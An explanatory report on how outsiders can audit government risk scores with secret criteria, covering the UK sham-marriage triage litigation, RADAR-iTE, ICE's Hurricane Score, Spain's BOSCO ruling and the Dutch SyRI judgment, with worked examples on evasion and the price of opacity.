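# Auditing government risk scores whose criteria are secret

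## Secret risk scores and the problem of checking them

A risk score is a number, or a pass/fail label, that an agency computes from data about a person and uses to decide who gets closer scrutiny. Governments score airline passengers, couples planning to marry, migrants under supervision and people whom the police suspect of extremism. They often refuse to publish how a score works, because people might then change their behaviour or answers to score lower without becoming less of a risk, or because publication would expose intelligence. A score may be unlawful, unfair or ineffective, but this is difficult for outsiders to check because the agency holds most of the evidence.

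US airlines were early users of secret risk scores. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Aviation Security* (2004) that the aviation regulator paid an airline to start building a computerised screening system in 1994. The system, CAPPS, went into service in 1998 and marked an estimated 15 percent of passengers as "selectees". A later American programme, Quiet Skies, used behavioural indicators and travel patterns to flag travellers who were on no watchlist, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2025). The government ended it in June 2025. The Republican chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security said that it had ended up "functioning solely as a political watch list", according to the committee's *Chairman Green Applauds Secretary Noem’s Move to Dismantle Quiet Skies Program* (2025). This was an opponent's accusation against the previous administration,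 and outsiders who did not know the criteria had little means of testing it.

Many of the best-documented scores today concern migrants. The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, rates people in one of its supervision programmes from 1 to 5 on their risk of absconding. The British interior ministry, the Home Office, uses computers to sort proposed marriages and immigration cases. Jones and Lanneau (2025) expect in *Automating Authority* that official plans in the European Union will put millions of lawful travellers through algorithmic profiling, some of it under ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa. The clearest case in counter-extremism is RADAR-iTE, a form that German police use to rate suspected Islamist extremists.

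### How a score works

Indicators are the individual features that count toward a score, such as a travel pattern. Each has a weight, usually a number of points. The agency flags anyone whose total reaches the cut-off. The criteria consist of the indicators, their weights and the cut-off, and an agency can publish one of these while keeping the others secret.

An invented score shows the arithmetic. It has five yes/no indicators, A to E, and a cut-off of 50.

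| Indicator | Points | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | yes | no |
| B | 25 | no | yes |
| C | 20 | yes | no |
| D | 15 | no | yes |
| E | 10 | no | no |
| **Total** | 100 | 50: flagged | 40: not flagged |

Of the 32 possible combinations of answers, 17 reach the cut-off. No single indicator is enough, and the only pairs that are enough are A with B and A with C. Someone who had the list of indicators but not the points could not know that replacing C with D lowers the first person's score from 50 to 45, which is below the cut-off.

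RADAR-iTE is hardly more complicated. The German Federal Government's *Zweijahresbilanz des Instruments RADAR-iTE*, an August 2019 written answer to members of parliament, describes the procedure. For most indicators, the officer marks whether it occurred in the last two years, longer ago or never. An Excel sheet then adds a point for each indicator that raises the risk and subtracts a point for each that lowers it. Certain indicators or combinations of indicators also affect the result independently of the total. The person is rated as "high" or "moderate" risk. The federal criminal police developed the scoring with the University of Konstanz and took the indicators from the research literature and from experts.

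Other agencies use a statistical procedure to choose the indicators and weights that best separate past cases with one known outcome from those with the other. The Home Office did this in 2018–19 for its tool for detecting sham marriages, which are entered into to get round immigration control. The tool has eight indicators, which the ministry calls "criteria", according to the Upper Tribunal's appeal ruling in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), which quotes the ministry's internal assessment. The most powerful indicators concern how the couple interact, including what the registrar noticed when the couple gave notice to marry. Having taken many flights together suggests a real relationship.

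A model trained on past cases can learn the biases of the officials who decided them. The charity Public Law Project made this point before the First-tier Tribunal in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). The training outcomes came from an older, rules-based system, an approach the Home Office itself had described as giving an opening for explicit discrimination. If officers used to investigate one nationality more closely, they will have found more sham marriages there, and a model trained on their results will keep flagging that nationality. Only the training data could show whether this happened with the marriage tool.

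ICE's Hurricane Score has a related weakness. The US Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists it as a machine-learning tool that works from observed absconding patterns. Fortune (2024) reported that its inputs included the number of violations, the time spent in the programme, and whether the person has a travel document. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, it also used the level of monitoring that the person had already received, so one officer's decision to watch somebody closely became an input to the score that the next officer consulted.

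### What a flag leads to

A flag usually leads to an inquiry and does not decide the case by itself. A couple who "fail" the marriage triage face a longer notice period and an investigation, and they are unlikely to get permission to marry if they have no good excuse for not cooperating. The German government says a "high" rating alone triggers no measures. The Home Office's other main tool, IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), recommends which case an official should take up next and for what purpose. The ICO, the information regulator, accepted in its *Decision notice* (2024) that officials write IPIC's rules, that the tool is not trained on past cases, and that staff may accept or reject each recommendation.

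How free that choice is in practice is disputed. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), the campaign group Privacy International reports that caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting an IPIC recommendation but not for accepting one. It also describes a second tool, for migrants whom the Home Office tracks by GPS, in which an automated "harm score" sets the minimum time a person must wear an ankle tag. If that description is right, the harm score does fix an outcome, and the usual assurance that a human decides would not apply to it.

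### Three kinds of secrecy

Formal classification is the strictest form of secrecy. An official judges that disclosure would damage national security and marks the material as classified, and then only people with a security clearance and a reason to see it may read it. Classification can cover the data as well as the criteria. The planned successor to CAPPS would have put each passenger into one of three risk categories, based partly on classified and intelligence databases. RADAR-iTE ratings may also draw on findings from German and foreign intelligence services. An auditor could therefore have the full list of indicators and still be unable to check whether a particular "yes" was true.

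An authority can use an exemption in a freedom-of-information law to withhold a document that has no security marking. For the British scores, the exemption is section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice the prevention of crime or the operation of immigration controls. According to the First-tier Tribunal, the harm must be "real, actual and of substance", disclosure must cause it, and the public interest in withholding the information must outweigh the public interest in releasing it. The requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to the tribunals. In both British cases, someone independent of the ministry read the withheld text.

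Freedom of information requests have produced limited disclosure. After Public Law Project complained, the Home Office released two of the eight marriage indicators, the number of shared trips and the age difference between the couple. It also released more of the IPIC papers while the Commissioner was investigating. The remaining refusals stood. Because a release under the Act is a release to the world at large, a refusal does not settle whether a court, an auditor or the affected person may see more. The German government refused members of parliament, rather than a request under an information law, on much the same ground as the British refusals. It said that naming the individual indicators would harm preventive policing and police tactics.

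Trade secrecy protects a company that sells a risk scoring system from competitors who might copy it. A government can deal with this by requiring inspection rights in the purchase contract or by buying from another company. Trade secrecy plays little part in the disputes over migration and extremism scores, because the Home Office developed the IPIC rules internally and RADAR-iTE is a police spreadsheet. In these cases the state itself wants the criteria kept secret, on grounds of security or law enforcement, so contract terms cannot solve the problem.

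### Wrong flags and unfair ones

A false positive is a person the score flags who does not have the property it is meant to detect. The number of false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the screened population that has the property. Suppose ten of 10,000 passengers are smugglers, a base rate of one in a thousand. Even if a score wrongly flags only one in a hundred innocent passengers, it will flag about a hundred innocent people and at most ten smugglers.

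The German figures show how hard it is to count such errors from outside. By 19 August 2019 the police had rated 497 people and put 186 of them, or 37 percent, at high risk. The base rate, the share who would really commit an attack, is unknown and presumably far lower. The government conceded that the instrument tends to over-warn but said that reviews of individual cases catch the false positives. Yet the federal police had done their in-depth individual analysis for only 97 people, so at least 89 of those rated high had not had one, though the state police forces may have done their own reviews. When members of parliament asked how many of the people rated as risks had since proved dangerous, and how many the police had arrested, the government replied that the federal police keep no statistics on measures in individual cases.

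A score can also be unfair to a group. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as nationality, age or religion, and a score does this if it uses the characteristic as an indicator. Privacy International suspects that IPIC discriminates directly, because the tool lets staff filter cases by nationality. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule does not name a protected group but affects it worse than others, and the authority cannot justify the rule. In the invented score, B might be a harmless-looking fact that is far more common among Romanians than among Canadians.

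The marriage tool has raised this worry. Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* reports that Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians fail the triage at disproportionate rates, and the First-tier Tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination". The Home Office official who released the age-difference indicator explained in an email that age is a protected characteristic, so the public should see how the ministry justified using it. The official said the other indicators could stay secret because they "do not use protected characteristics".

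For indirect discrimination, this reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Indirect discrimination by nationality comes from indicators that do not mention nationality, so an explanation of the gap would most likely be found in the six unpublished ones. The tribunal refused disclosure for a different reason. It thought disclosure would not help much, since the referrals that feed the tool could also be discriminatory. That may be so, but it is a reason to want the referral figures as well as the indicators.

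### Who might check, and what they lack

People often do not know that there is anything to check. Public Law Project says that couples can have their marriage delayed without learning that a machine was involved. Privacy International found that people whose cases go through IPIC received no information about it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted in *Canada Border Services Agency* (2017) that Canadian air travellers have no way of knowing that they match a secret targeting rule. In the invented score again, suppose that a clerk ticks C by mistake for a woman whose only true indicator is A, so her file shows 50 instead of 30. If she knew that C was on the list, she could perhaps correct the error with one document, but otherwise she has no reason to bring it up.

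A judge can sometimes see the criteria. Judge Zachary Citron of the Upper Tribunal saw the unpublished marriage indicators in a closed part of the hearing. But a judge in that position doesn't hear from an opponent of the agency who has also read the criteria and can explain what is wrong with them. Citron also had to decide only whether the lower tribunal had made an error of law in upholding the refusal to publish, not whether the tool itself is lawful. A judge may also see less than he did. In the Dutch litigation over SyRI, a welfare-fraud system, the court did not see the model.

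An inspector with a right of access can read the criteria and case files together. The person being scored can't do this, and usually neither can a judge. But the inspector depends on the agency to run tests and record them. In 2004, GAO found that the agency building the successor to CAPPS had not yet determined how accurate its databases were or shown that its search tools worked. About two decades later, according to Lawfare, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had not done enough to document how it tests AI systems for effects on privacy and civil rights.

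The public, including journalists, charities and academics, has neither the full criteria nor the cases. For RADAR-iTE, it has eight subject headings, including violent behaviour, weapons, and the person's work and social situation. For the marriage tool, it has two indicators, no weights, and a graph of results by nationality, which Public Law Project complained was incompletely labelled. The charity could argue from the graph that some nationalities fail more often than their numbers would suggest, but it could not tell which indicators were responsible or whether the Home Office had a good reason for using them.

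## Does publishing the criteria help people evade them?

The Home Office keeps most of its marriage indicators secret because it expects people to use them to avoid detection. According to the Upper Tribunal, it told the Information Commissioner that individuals would change their behaviour to avoid meeting the criteria, and that organised crime groups, which coerce vulnerable people into sham marriages, would sell advice based on them. The Dutch State gave much the same reason for withholding the model behind SyRI. The worry is reasonable, but whether it justifies secrecy depends on the particular score, and the Home Office offered few facts about its own.

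### The argument for secrecy

The argument has five premises:

1. People who want to avoid a flag would learn the criteria.
2. They could cheaply change the features that the criteria measure.
3. The change would lower their score but not the risk they pose.
4. The agency could not repair the loss, for example by changing the criteria.
5. The loss would outweigh what the public gains from disclosure.

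To justify secrecy, an agency needs all five premises to hold for each indicator. A person's age and their answers to a registrar can count toward the same score, and a good reason for hiding the answers may not justify hiding the age. An agency that withholds the whole list has to show either that the premises hold for every item or that items harmless to publish alone would help people evade the score when combined.

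People are most likely to learn published criteria when an organiser is involved. Most couples give notice to marry once and have no reason to read the Home Office's equality assessment, whereas a criminal who arranges dozens of marriages can use what they learn in all of them. But an organiser can also learn about the criteria without publication, because the Home Office writes to each couple to say whether it will investigate. Secrecy therefore works best against people who deal with the system only once, most of whom are honest.

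### Testing the premises

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg examine the argument that disclosure helps people evade the criteria. They consider how closely an indicator tracks what the agency cares about, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it would lead to a wrong decision. They conclude that disclosure lets people adapt in a fairly narrow range of cases, and that an agency can often reveal a good deal about the features it uses without creating a serious risk of evasion.

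Fixed traits are the clearest example of criteria that individuals cannot evade by changing their behaviour, since nobody can lower a score by changing their place of birth. Joseph Tomlinson, a professor of public law, relied on this point in his evidence for Public Law Project before the First-tier Tribunal, giving race, sex, disability and nationality as examples. His argument leaves out a possibility raised by Judge Citron of the Upper Tribunal, that a criminal network could arrange sham marriages between people who meet fewer of the criteria. An organiser can do this even when the criteria are fixed traits, but a network that can use only certain people has fewer recruits.

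People can change other features, but doing so takes money or effort. A couple who barely know each other would have to buy tickets and travel together to build up a record of shared flights. Lying is easier, but it works only where the agency relies on what people tell it. The right to live in Britain is worth far more than a few air fares, so an expense that would deter someone from cheating to get a small benefit might not deter a person entering a sham marriage.

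Some changes people make to lower their scores also lower their real risk. ICE's Hurricane Score reportedly counts violations of supervision rules. A migrant who learns this and starts following the rules is doing what ICE wants, so the assumption that risk stays the same when the score falls is wrong in this case.

Public Law Project asked for the indicators but not their weights. Its barrister argued that without the weights nobody could be confident that a change would have any effect. The invented score from the previous section, with five indicators and a cut-off of 50, allows a rough test of this argument. Suppose that each of the 17 flagged combinations is equally common and that a person can remove one of the changeable indicators that apply to them. Someone who knows the points removes the one that lowers their score most, and someone who has only the list picks at random.

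| What the person knows | Indicators the person can change | Flagged combinations that drop below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| List, points and cut-off | All five | 13 of 17 |
| List only | All five | 9.5 of 17 on average |
| List, points and cut-off | C, D and E | 7 of 17 |
| List only | C, D and E | 6 of 17 on average |

Hiding the points helps the agency somewhat, but making A and B traits that people cannot change helps it more. In a simple points system, the list of indicators gives away much of the useful information, because removing any indicator on it never raises a person's risk score.

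The marriage tool is more complicated. According to the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, it is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each built from a different random selection of past cases. The Home Office wrote in its equality assessment that a larger value of one feature does not necessarily make a pass or a fail more likely. If so, a person with only the list of criteria might not know whether a higher or lower value would help them pass. But staff sort the Scottish and Northern Irish referrals by hand "against the same risk factors", according to the Upper Tribunal's summary of ministry guidance. Unless those staff have further instructions, a person must be able to learn something useful from the list.

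Random checks could let an agency repair the loss that publication causes. If it also examines a random share *r* of the people who score below the cut-off, nobody can reduce their chance of scrutiny below *r* by changing their behaviour. The agency can also use the checks to see whether more people who should be investigated are passing after publication, but a small sample may find too few cases to measure this. Over one year spanning 2019 and 2020, the Home Office investigated 1,299 of the 16,600 proposed marriages with a non-European partner that reached it, according to the book chapter *The Home Office Laboratory*. Randomly checking one in a hundred of the others would have meant about 153 more investigations. If two in a hundred of those couples were entering sham marriages, the checks would have found about three cases, too few to tell a real increase from chance. Larger samples would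 make an increase easier to detect but would put more honest couples through an intrusive inquiry.

An agency can also publish its criteria after it has stopped using them. In early 2023 the Home Office told Public Law Project that the tool now had six criteria instead of eight, but not when or why it had changed them, the Legal Action Group reports. The ministry can evidently replace criteria, and it has little reason to hide those it has dropped, though it would have more reason if the new version reused most of the old ones. Late publication would let outsiders judge whether past flags were lawful, but it would not help a couple whose wedding the ministry is holding up now.

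The claim that publishing criteria could expose intelligence sources is separate from the claim about evasion, and most of these replies do not answer it. If a score counts a fact that the state could know only from an informant or an intercepted call, naming the indicator may expose the source, even if nobody tries to lower their score. Hiding the weights or using random checks does not prevent this. Describing the indicator more vaguely helps, as does delaying publication if the source is no longer active by then.

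This claim covers only the indicators that depend on such sources. The publicly known marriage indicators come from registrars, travel records and dates of birth. Even so, British officials routinely cite national security to refuse information requests about AI in the immigration system, according to *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group.

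### A model of adaptation

Computer scientists study adaptation under the name of strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two players, which for a risk score would be the agency and the person scored. The agency publishes a rule *f* that gives every set of features a result, +1 for a pass and −1 for a flag. A person with true features *x* may then present different features *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses *y* to make

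*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

as large as possible. A pass is worth 2 more than a flag, so a person who would otherwise fail adapts only if doing so costs less than 2. The agency applies its rule to *y*, but the correct answer depends on *x*. The model therefore takes for granted that the change lowers the score without lowering the risk, which makes it a fair test of the argument for secrecy.

Hardt and colleagues show that an agency can sometimes publish a rule that accounts for how people will adapt to it. If the difficulty of changing one's features depends only on a value for the old features and a value for the new ones, an algorithm can efficiently find a rule almost as accurate as the best possible published rule. Without that restriction, even finding a good approximation to the best rule is computationally intractable in general.

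An agency that publishes its cut-off can plan for evasion by setting it lower. In a simple example, scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, everyone at 50 or above is a real risk, and nobody below 50 is. Anyone can lower their score by up to 10 points, and finds the effort worthwhile if it gets them below the cut-off. If the agency publishes a cut-off of 50, people between 50 and 59 lower their scores to 49 and escape. If it publishes a cut-off of 40, it still catches everyone who started at 50 or above, because they can get no lower than 40. Harmless people between 40 and 49 can get below 40 and pass, so the rule makes no errors, but they have to make an effort to avoid being flagged.

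If the agency keeps the cut-off of 40 but hides it, harmless people between 40 and 49 do not know they need to act, so they do nothing and get flagged. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls this loss the "price of opacity", defined as a rule's error rate when people do not know it minus its error rate when they do. If the price is positive, secrecy has made the rule less accurate.

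Let *p* be the share of people whose result changes when the agency hides the rule, and let *e* be the error rate of the published rule. Because there are only two possible results, each change either corrects an error or creates one. Hiding the rule can correct errors for at most *e* of the population, so it must create errors for at least *p* − *e*. The net increase in error is at least *p* − 2*e*, and hiding the rule makes it less accurate whenever *p* is greater than 2*e*. If the published rule is wrong for 3 percent of people and secrecy changes the result for 10 percent, the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues use a slightly different version, which replaces *e* with the lowest error that any published rule could achieve and adds a margin for how close the agency's rule comes to it.

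The result shows that secrecy does not always make a score more accurate, but it does not prove that the Home Office should publish its criteria. First, the comparison uses a rule that the agency designed for people who know it. If an agency could keep its rule completely secret, it could use the cut-off of 50 in the example and make no errors. Secrecy is rarely perfect, though, and Ghalme and colleagues study people who try to work out the rule from others' results and act on mistaken guesses. Second, the model counts every error equally, while a ministry may think it worse to miss a trafficker than to delay a wedding.

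To apply the condition to the marriage tool, the Home Office would have to estimate *p*, *e* and the number of honest couples who could help themselves if they knew the criteria, for instance by making sure the record of their trips together was complete. Neither tribunal had such figures.

### The marriage triage case

The Home Office began using an automated system to detect sham marriages in March 2015 and replaced it with the current version in April 2019, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021). It trained the new model on three years of past referrals. In November 2020, Public Law Project asked for the equality assessment and internal guidance. The Home Office sent a 15-page assessment but blacked out the list of eight indicators.

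The ministry later disclosed two of the eight indicators, shared trips and age difference. The text around the list had already revealed a third, the registrar's observation of the couple. The Upper Tribunal therefore treated these three as public, and the other five stayed secret.

The assessment included a graph of results by nationality, which Tomlinson described to the First-tier Tribunal. Between 20 and 25 percent of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed the triage, compared with around 15 percent of couples with a Pakistani partner and around 10 percent of couples with an Indian partner. The tool had processed more than about 1,250 couples each for Pakistan, India, Albania and Romania, so chance cannot explain the gap between the Indian and Romanian rates. It had processed fewer than 500 each for Greece and Bulgaria.

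The Home Office said that couples of these nationalities more often meet the combination of criteria that produces a fail. That describes the gap but does not justify it, since the gap could come from real differences in the number of sham marriages or from past bias among registrars or investigators. Tomlinson compared the rates with each nationality's share of the migrant population, which is weak evidence because migrants of different nationalities do not marry at the same rate or in the same circumstances. The number of flagged couples in each group whose marriages turned out to be genuine would be much stronger evidence. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who also gave evidence, thought an outsider could investigate the discrimination using the inputs and the results by group, without the weights.

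The First-tier Tribunal read the withheld indicators and dismissed the charity's case in February 2023. It found it "predictable" that interested people would adapt their behaviour or their answers, and expected that people would give the Home Office less information voluntarily. It also said the Home Office was best placed to judge the harm from disclosure. When the charity pointed out that some indicators were already public, the tribunal cited the mosaic effect, the risk that separate pieces of information, each harmless alone, become useful when combined.

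This reply has some force, since each additional indicator tells an organiser more. But the mosaic effect is a reason to examine each of the five remaining items closely. The tribunal published no such analysis, though it could hardly have done so without naming them. The charity had argued in September 2021 that the assessment already revealed some of the criteria, so the Home Office had more than a year before the hearing in January 2023 to look for couples adapting to them, and it produced no evidence of any.

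The tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but this did not change the result because the panel thought people had other remedies. They could ask for information about automated decisions under data protection law, or seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether an official decision or policy is lawful. The tribunal also observed that the charity had been able to show indirect discrimination without the criteria, so nothing stopped it from going to court. This point has some force, because once a claimant shows the unequal effect, the Home Office has to justify it. But the claimant would struggle to answer that justification without knowing which indicators caused the effect.

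Another reason the tribunal gave less weight to the criteria was that the triage only starts an investigation and does not decide whether a marriage is a sham. But the investigation itself harms genuine couples.

Public Law Project appealed, and the Upper Tribunal dismissed the appeal on all grounds in February 2024. Judge Citron held that a reasonable tribunal could expect people to adapt to published criteria, even without examples from comparable systems, because the scheme targets dishonest people and criminal groups are involved. He was reviewing the decision for errors of law, so his ruling does not establish that people would adapt. He also held that the first tribunal had given weight to the Home Office's view while still making its own judgment. He accepted that it should have dealt with the immigration and crime exemptions to data protection rights, but thought the omission had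 made no difference to the result.

His treatment of the two professors shows how keeping criteria secret can make the secrecy harder to challenge. He gave their evidence less weight partly because it was general and did not predict what would happen if these particular criteria became public. He recognised that this was because they did not know the criteria and sham marriages were not their field. An expert on sham marriages would not have known the criteria either. The only opinions based on the actual list came from the ministry that wanted to hide it and the Commissioner who had agreed with the ministry.

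The charity had also asked for the full analysis behind the nationality graph, but no tribunal ruled on whether the Home Office holds the figures used to draw it. The Commissioner overlooked this request in his decision notice, apologised, and invited the First-tier Tribunal to issue a new notice stating that the Home Office held nothing more. The tribunal refused because it regarded the matter as a new request. Judge Citron disagreed with that reason but reached the same result, because tribunals hear appeals against the Commissioner's decisions and the Commissioner had made none on this request. The judge mentioned judicial review of the Commissioner as a possible remedy.

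Two weeks after the 2023 ruling, Public Law Project followed the tribunal's suggestion and sent the Home Office the formal letter that precedes a judicial review. It alleged that the ministry had indirectly discriminated by nationality, failed to carry out its equality duties, and breached the transparency rules in data protection law. It also argued that if officials did not review every fail, the Home Secretary had unlawfully left a decision to a machine. According to the Legal Action Group, the ministry replied that since at least the end of 2021, staff had reviewed every fail before deciding whether to investigate. That reply weakened the last complaint, at least for later cases, but did not affect the discrimination complaint. The challenge appears never to have reached a judgment.

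Home Office staff still triage couples by assessing them against risk factors, under guidance issued in November 2025 (Home Office, 2025). In the 2021 edition, a fail "will" extend the couple's notice period, but in the 2025 edition it "may" do so after further scrutiny by a decision maker. Through its letters and requests, the charity learned some of the facts about human review, but it did not obtain the remaining indicators.

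### The BOSCO ruling

Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, reached the opposite result in a case about a different kind of tool. BOSCO is a government program that electricity companies use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable consumers. The court's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) recounts that Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, asked for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code in September 2018. The transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, and two courts upheld that exception. Civio reported that the program had wrongly turned down widows and had asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require. It wanted the code so it could look for more errors.

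The government's security argument was about hackers. A technical report warned that an attacker could study the code, find a previously unknown flaw and use it to reach databases on people's income, disabilities and experience of gender violence. The government did not rely on the risk that applicants would change their answers. The lower courts had cited an exemption that protects inspection and control, which might have covered that risk. The Tribunal Supremo rejected the exemption because the appeal court had given no reasons for applying it, and so never considered whether disclosure would help people cheat.

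The court did not accept a general risk as a sufficient reason for secrecy. The judges agreed that releasing source code makes any flaws in it more serious, but reasoned that this is true of all source code, so if it were enough, nobody could ever obtain any. The law required the lower courts to weigh the risk against the public interest, and the appeal court had not done so. The judges thought that outside scrutiny could also make software safer, and pointed out that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. They found the security risks of BOSCO poorly specified and confined to a narrow operation. The public interest in checking the program was strong because it affected people's social rights, gave no reasons when it rejected someone, and had no independent supervisor. The court found an official description of how the program worked insufficient and ordered the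 government to hand over the code.

BOSCO is an easier case for disclosure than the marriage tool. Spanish law already sets out who qualifies for the discount, so applicants know the criteria, and the code shows only whether the program applies them correctly, whereas the marriage tool's code would reveal the criteria. The ruling therefore does not resolve the British argument that people would adapt to published criteria.

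The BOSCO reasoning about general risks is still relevant. Dishonest people would use the criteria of almost any system for detecting dishonesty if they had them, just as publishing almost any source code makes it more vulnerable. A Spanish court that followed this reasoning would want to know how much worse the marriage tool would perform if the Home Office published a particular indicator. The British tribunals read the indicators and weighed the public interest, but they did not require such an estimate.

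The Spanish judges also suggested that the government could limit the harm to its copyright by attaching conditions to access, such as a ban on passing the code on or a duty of confidentiality. The British Act gave the tribunals no such option, so they could not order the Home Office to show the five indicators to the charity alone.

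## The SyRI judgment: a court that could not check the model

The British tribunals read the withheld marriage indicators before ruling that the Home Office could keep them secret. In the Dutch SyRI case, the State did not show its risk model even to the judges, and the State lost. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") searched government records for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. It had a legal basis from 2014, in legislation that parliament adopted without debate (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2021).

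### How SyRI scored people

Two or more public bodies could form a partnership and ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI on their combined records. Municipalities, the tax administration, the benefit agencies, the labour inspectorate and the immigration service could take part. The police and prosecutors could not request a project, but they could ask for its results.

The Hague District Court (2020) lists the 17 categories of data that the legislation allowed, including work, tax, fines, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. One category covers whether a person has a duty to follow a civic integration programme. This duty applies mainly to newcomers, so the data could reveal that someone was a migrant even if no indicator used nationality.

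A project went through five steps:

1. A foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau collected the records and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. It kept a separate key file that linked the codes to real identities.
2. Software compared the coded records with the risk model, gave points for each indicator, and marked the cases that reached the cut-off as potential hits.
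3. The foundation used the key file to identify the potential hits and sent all their data to the ministry. It then had four weeks to destroy the project files it still held.
4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the potential hits and decided which ones deserved investigation.
5. The minister sent a risk report on each of those cases to the bodies that had asked for the project.

The ministry could keep a risk report for up to two years. The report could not be the only ground for a penalty. Nobody had to tell the subject of a report that it existed, but the subject could find out by asking.

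The State explained the scoring only in outline. The points depended partly on how improbable an indicator was, and rarer indicators scored higher. Rarity has some relevance, because a feature that nearly everyone has cannot single anybody out, but the strength of an indicator as evidence of fraud depends on how much more common it is among fraudsters than among honest people. Suppose that 1 in 100 households rents several garages, whether honest or fraudulent, while savings rise sharply in 20 of every 100 honest households and 60 of every 100 fraudulent ones. The rise in savings triples the odds of fraud and the garages leave them unchanged, yet a score that counted only rarity would give the garages more points.

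A feature can also be rare nationally but common in a minority, whose members would then get points for living as their neighbours do. The State said that the labour inspectorate had validated the model, so the real scores may have avoided these errors, but no outsider could tell. The public had only a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that grows sharply within a year, or two people who claim benefits from different addresses while living together. The government kept the model, the algorithm and the analysts' method secret. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that it also refused to give them to parliament, because it feared they would become public and help fraudsters.

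### What the court accepted

A coalition of civil society organisations sued the State in March 2018. Two well-known writers joined them, but the court declared the writers' claims inadmissible because they had given no facts connecting their private lives with data in SyRI. People rarely have such facts about a system that does not notify them. The organisations' case could go ahead because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of the public.

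The main claim concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves one of the aims listed in the article, and is necessary in a democratic society. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued about whether the State could justify the interference.

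The State won several of these arguments. The court agreed that fraud undermines support for social security and that the government should use new technology against it. It found a pressing social need (para. 6.76), citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and one billion euros in welfare fraud. It did not require the State to prove in advance that SyRI worked. It also said that using risk profiles to select people for inspection does not in itself breach Article 8 (para. 6.102).

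The parties also disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning, a kind of machine learning whose results are hard to trace, while the State described a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts. In paragraph 6.49 the court said that it could not assess the State's account, because the State had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators and had offered no other objectively verifiable information. The State said that citizens could adjust their conduct if it disclosed this information, and the court called the State's decision to withhold it a deliberate choice.

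Although the court could not check the model, it assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, relying on what ministers had told parliament. But the court was reviewing the legislation, which did not rule out using deep learning later.

### Why the State lost

The court first counted secrecy against the State when it assessed how serious the interference was. A risk report had a significant effect on a person, even though it did not always lead to an investigation, and the person might never learn of it. The State pointed to a model letter that municipalities could send to residents before a project. The court gave the letter little weight because the legislation did not require anyone to send it.

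The court then asked whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. It found that the legislation did not show which facts could justify a finding of increased risk, how the model worked, or how the inspectorate had validated it (paragraphs 6.87 to 6.89). The court therefore could not verify how the decision tree worked, and it found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report (paragraph 6.90).

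Paragraphs 6.91 to 6.94 deal with discrimination. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court did not think this was necessarily disproportionate, but it was concerned that because SyRI could link so much data, it might make connections based on bias, for example against people of lower socio-economic status or with an immigration background. The State answered that analysts checked the hits for false positives. The court found this insufficient because the public did not know how the analysts made their selection, the people concerned were not told, and the data protection authority supervised only in general terms and afterwards.

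In paragraph 6.95, the court concluded that the legislation needed to provide insight into the indicators and the model, or at least "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". SyRI had neither. The court did not hold that a government must always publish its indicators, and it did not list safeguards that would have been enough. It did require them to be legal, so a ministry that invites an expert to look at its model, but could stop doing so next year, would not meet that requirement.

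The court also found that SyRI lacked one safeguard, a review by an independent third party before each project. Each participating body had to judge whether the project needed the data it held, but no independent party examined all the linked files together to decide whether the whole project was proportionate. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The labour inspectorate sat on this group, could take part in projects and made the final selection of suspects.

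The State had assessed the privacy risks of the legislation as a whole, but not of each project. The court did not accept the State's explanation for this, noting that there seemed to have been only five projects since the legislation took effect.

The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding because they breached Article 8. In paragraph 6.115, it refused to order the State to disclose the models used in two projects. The claimants could ask for the models in the administrative courts, and the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the State to hand them over.

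### Would a confidential audit have been enough?

In a confidential audit, someone from outside the agency examines the secret criteria and publishes only part of the findings. Paragraph 6.95 seems to allow such an audit, because it treats compensating safeguards as an alternative to disclosure. The court's refusal to order disclosure supports this reading. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that a court might approve a similar system if the government were more transparent about it.

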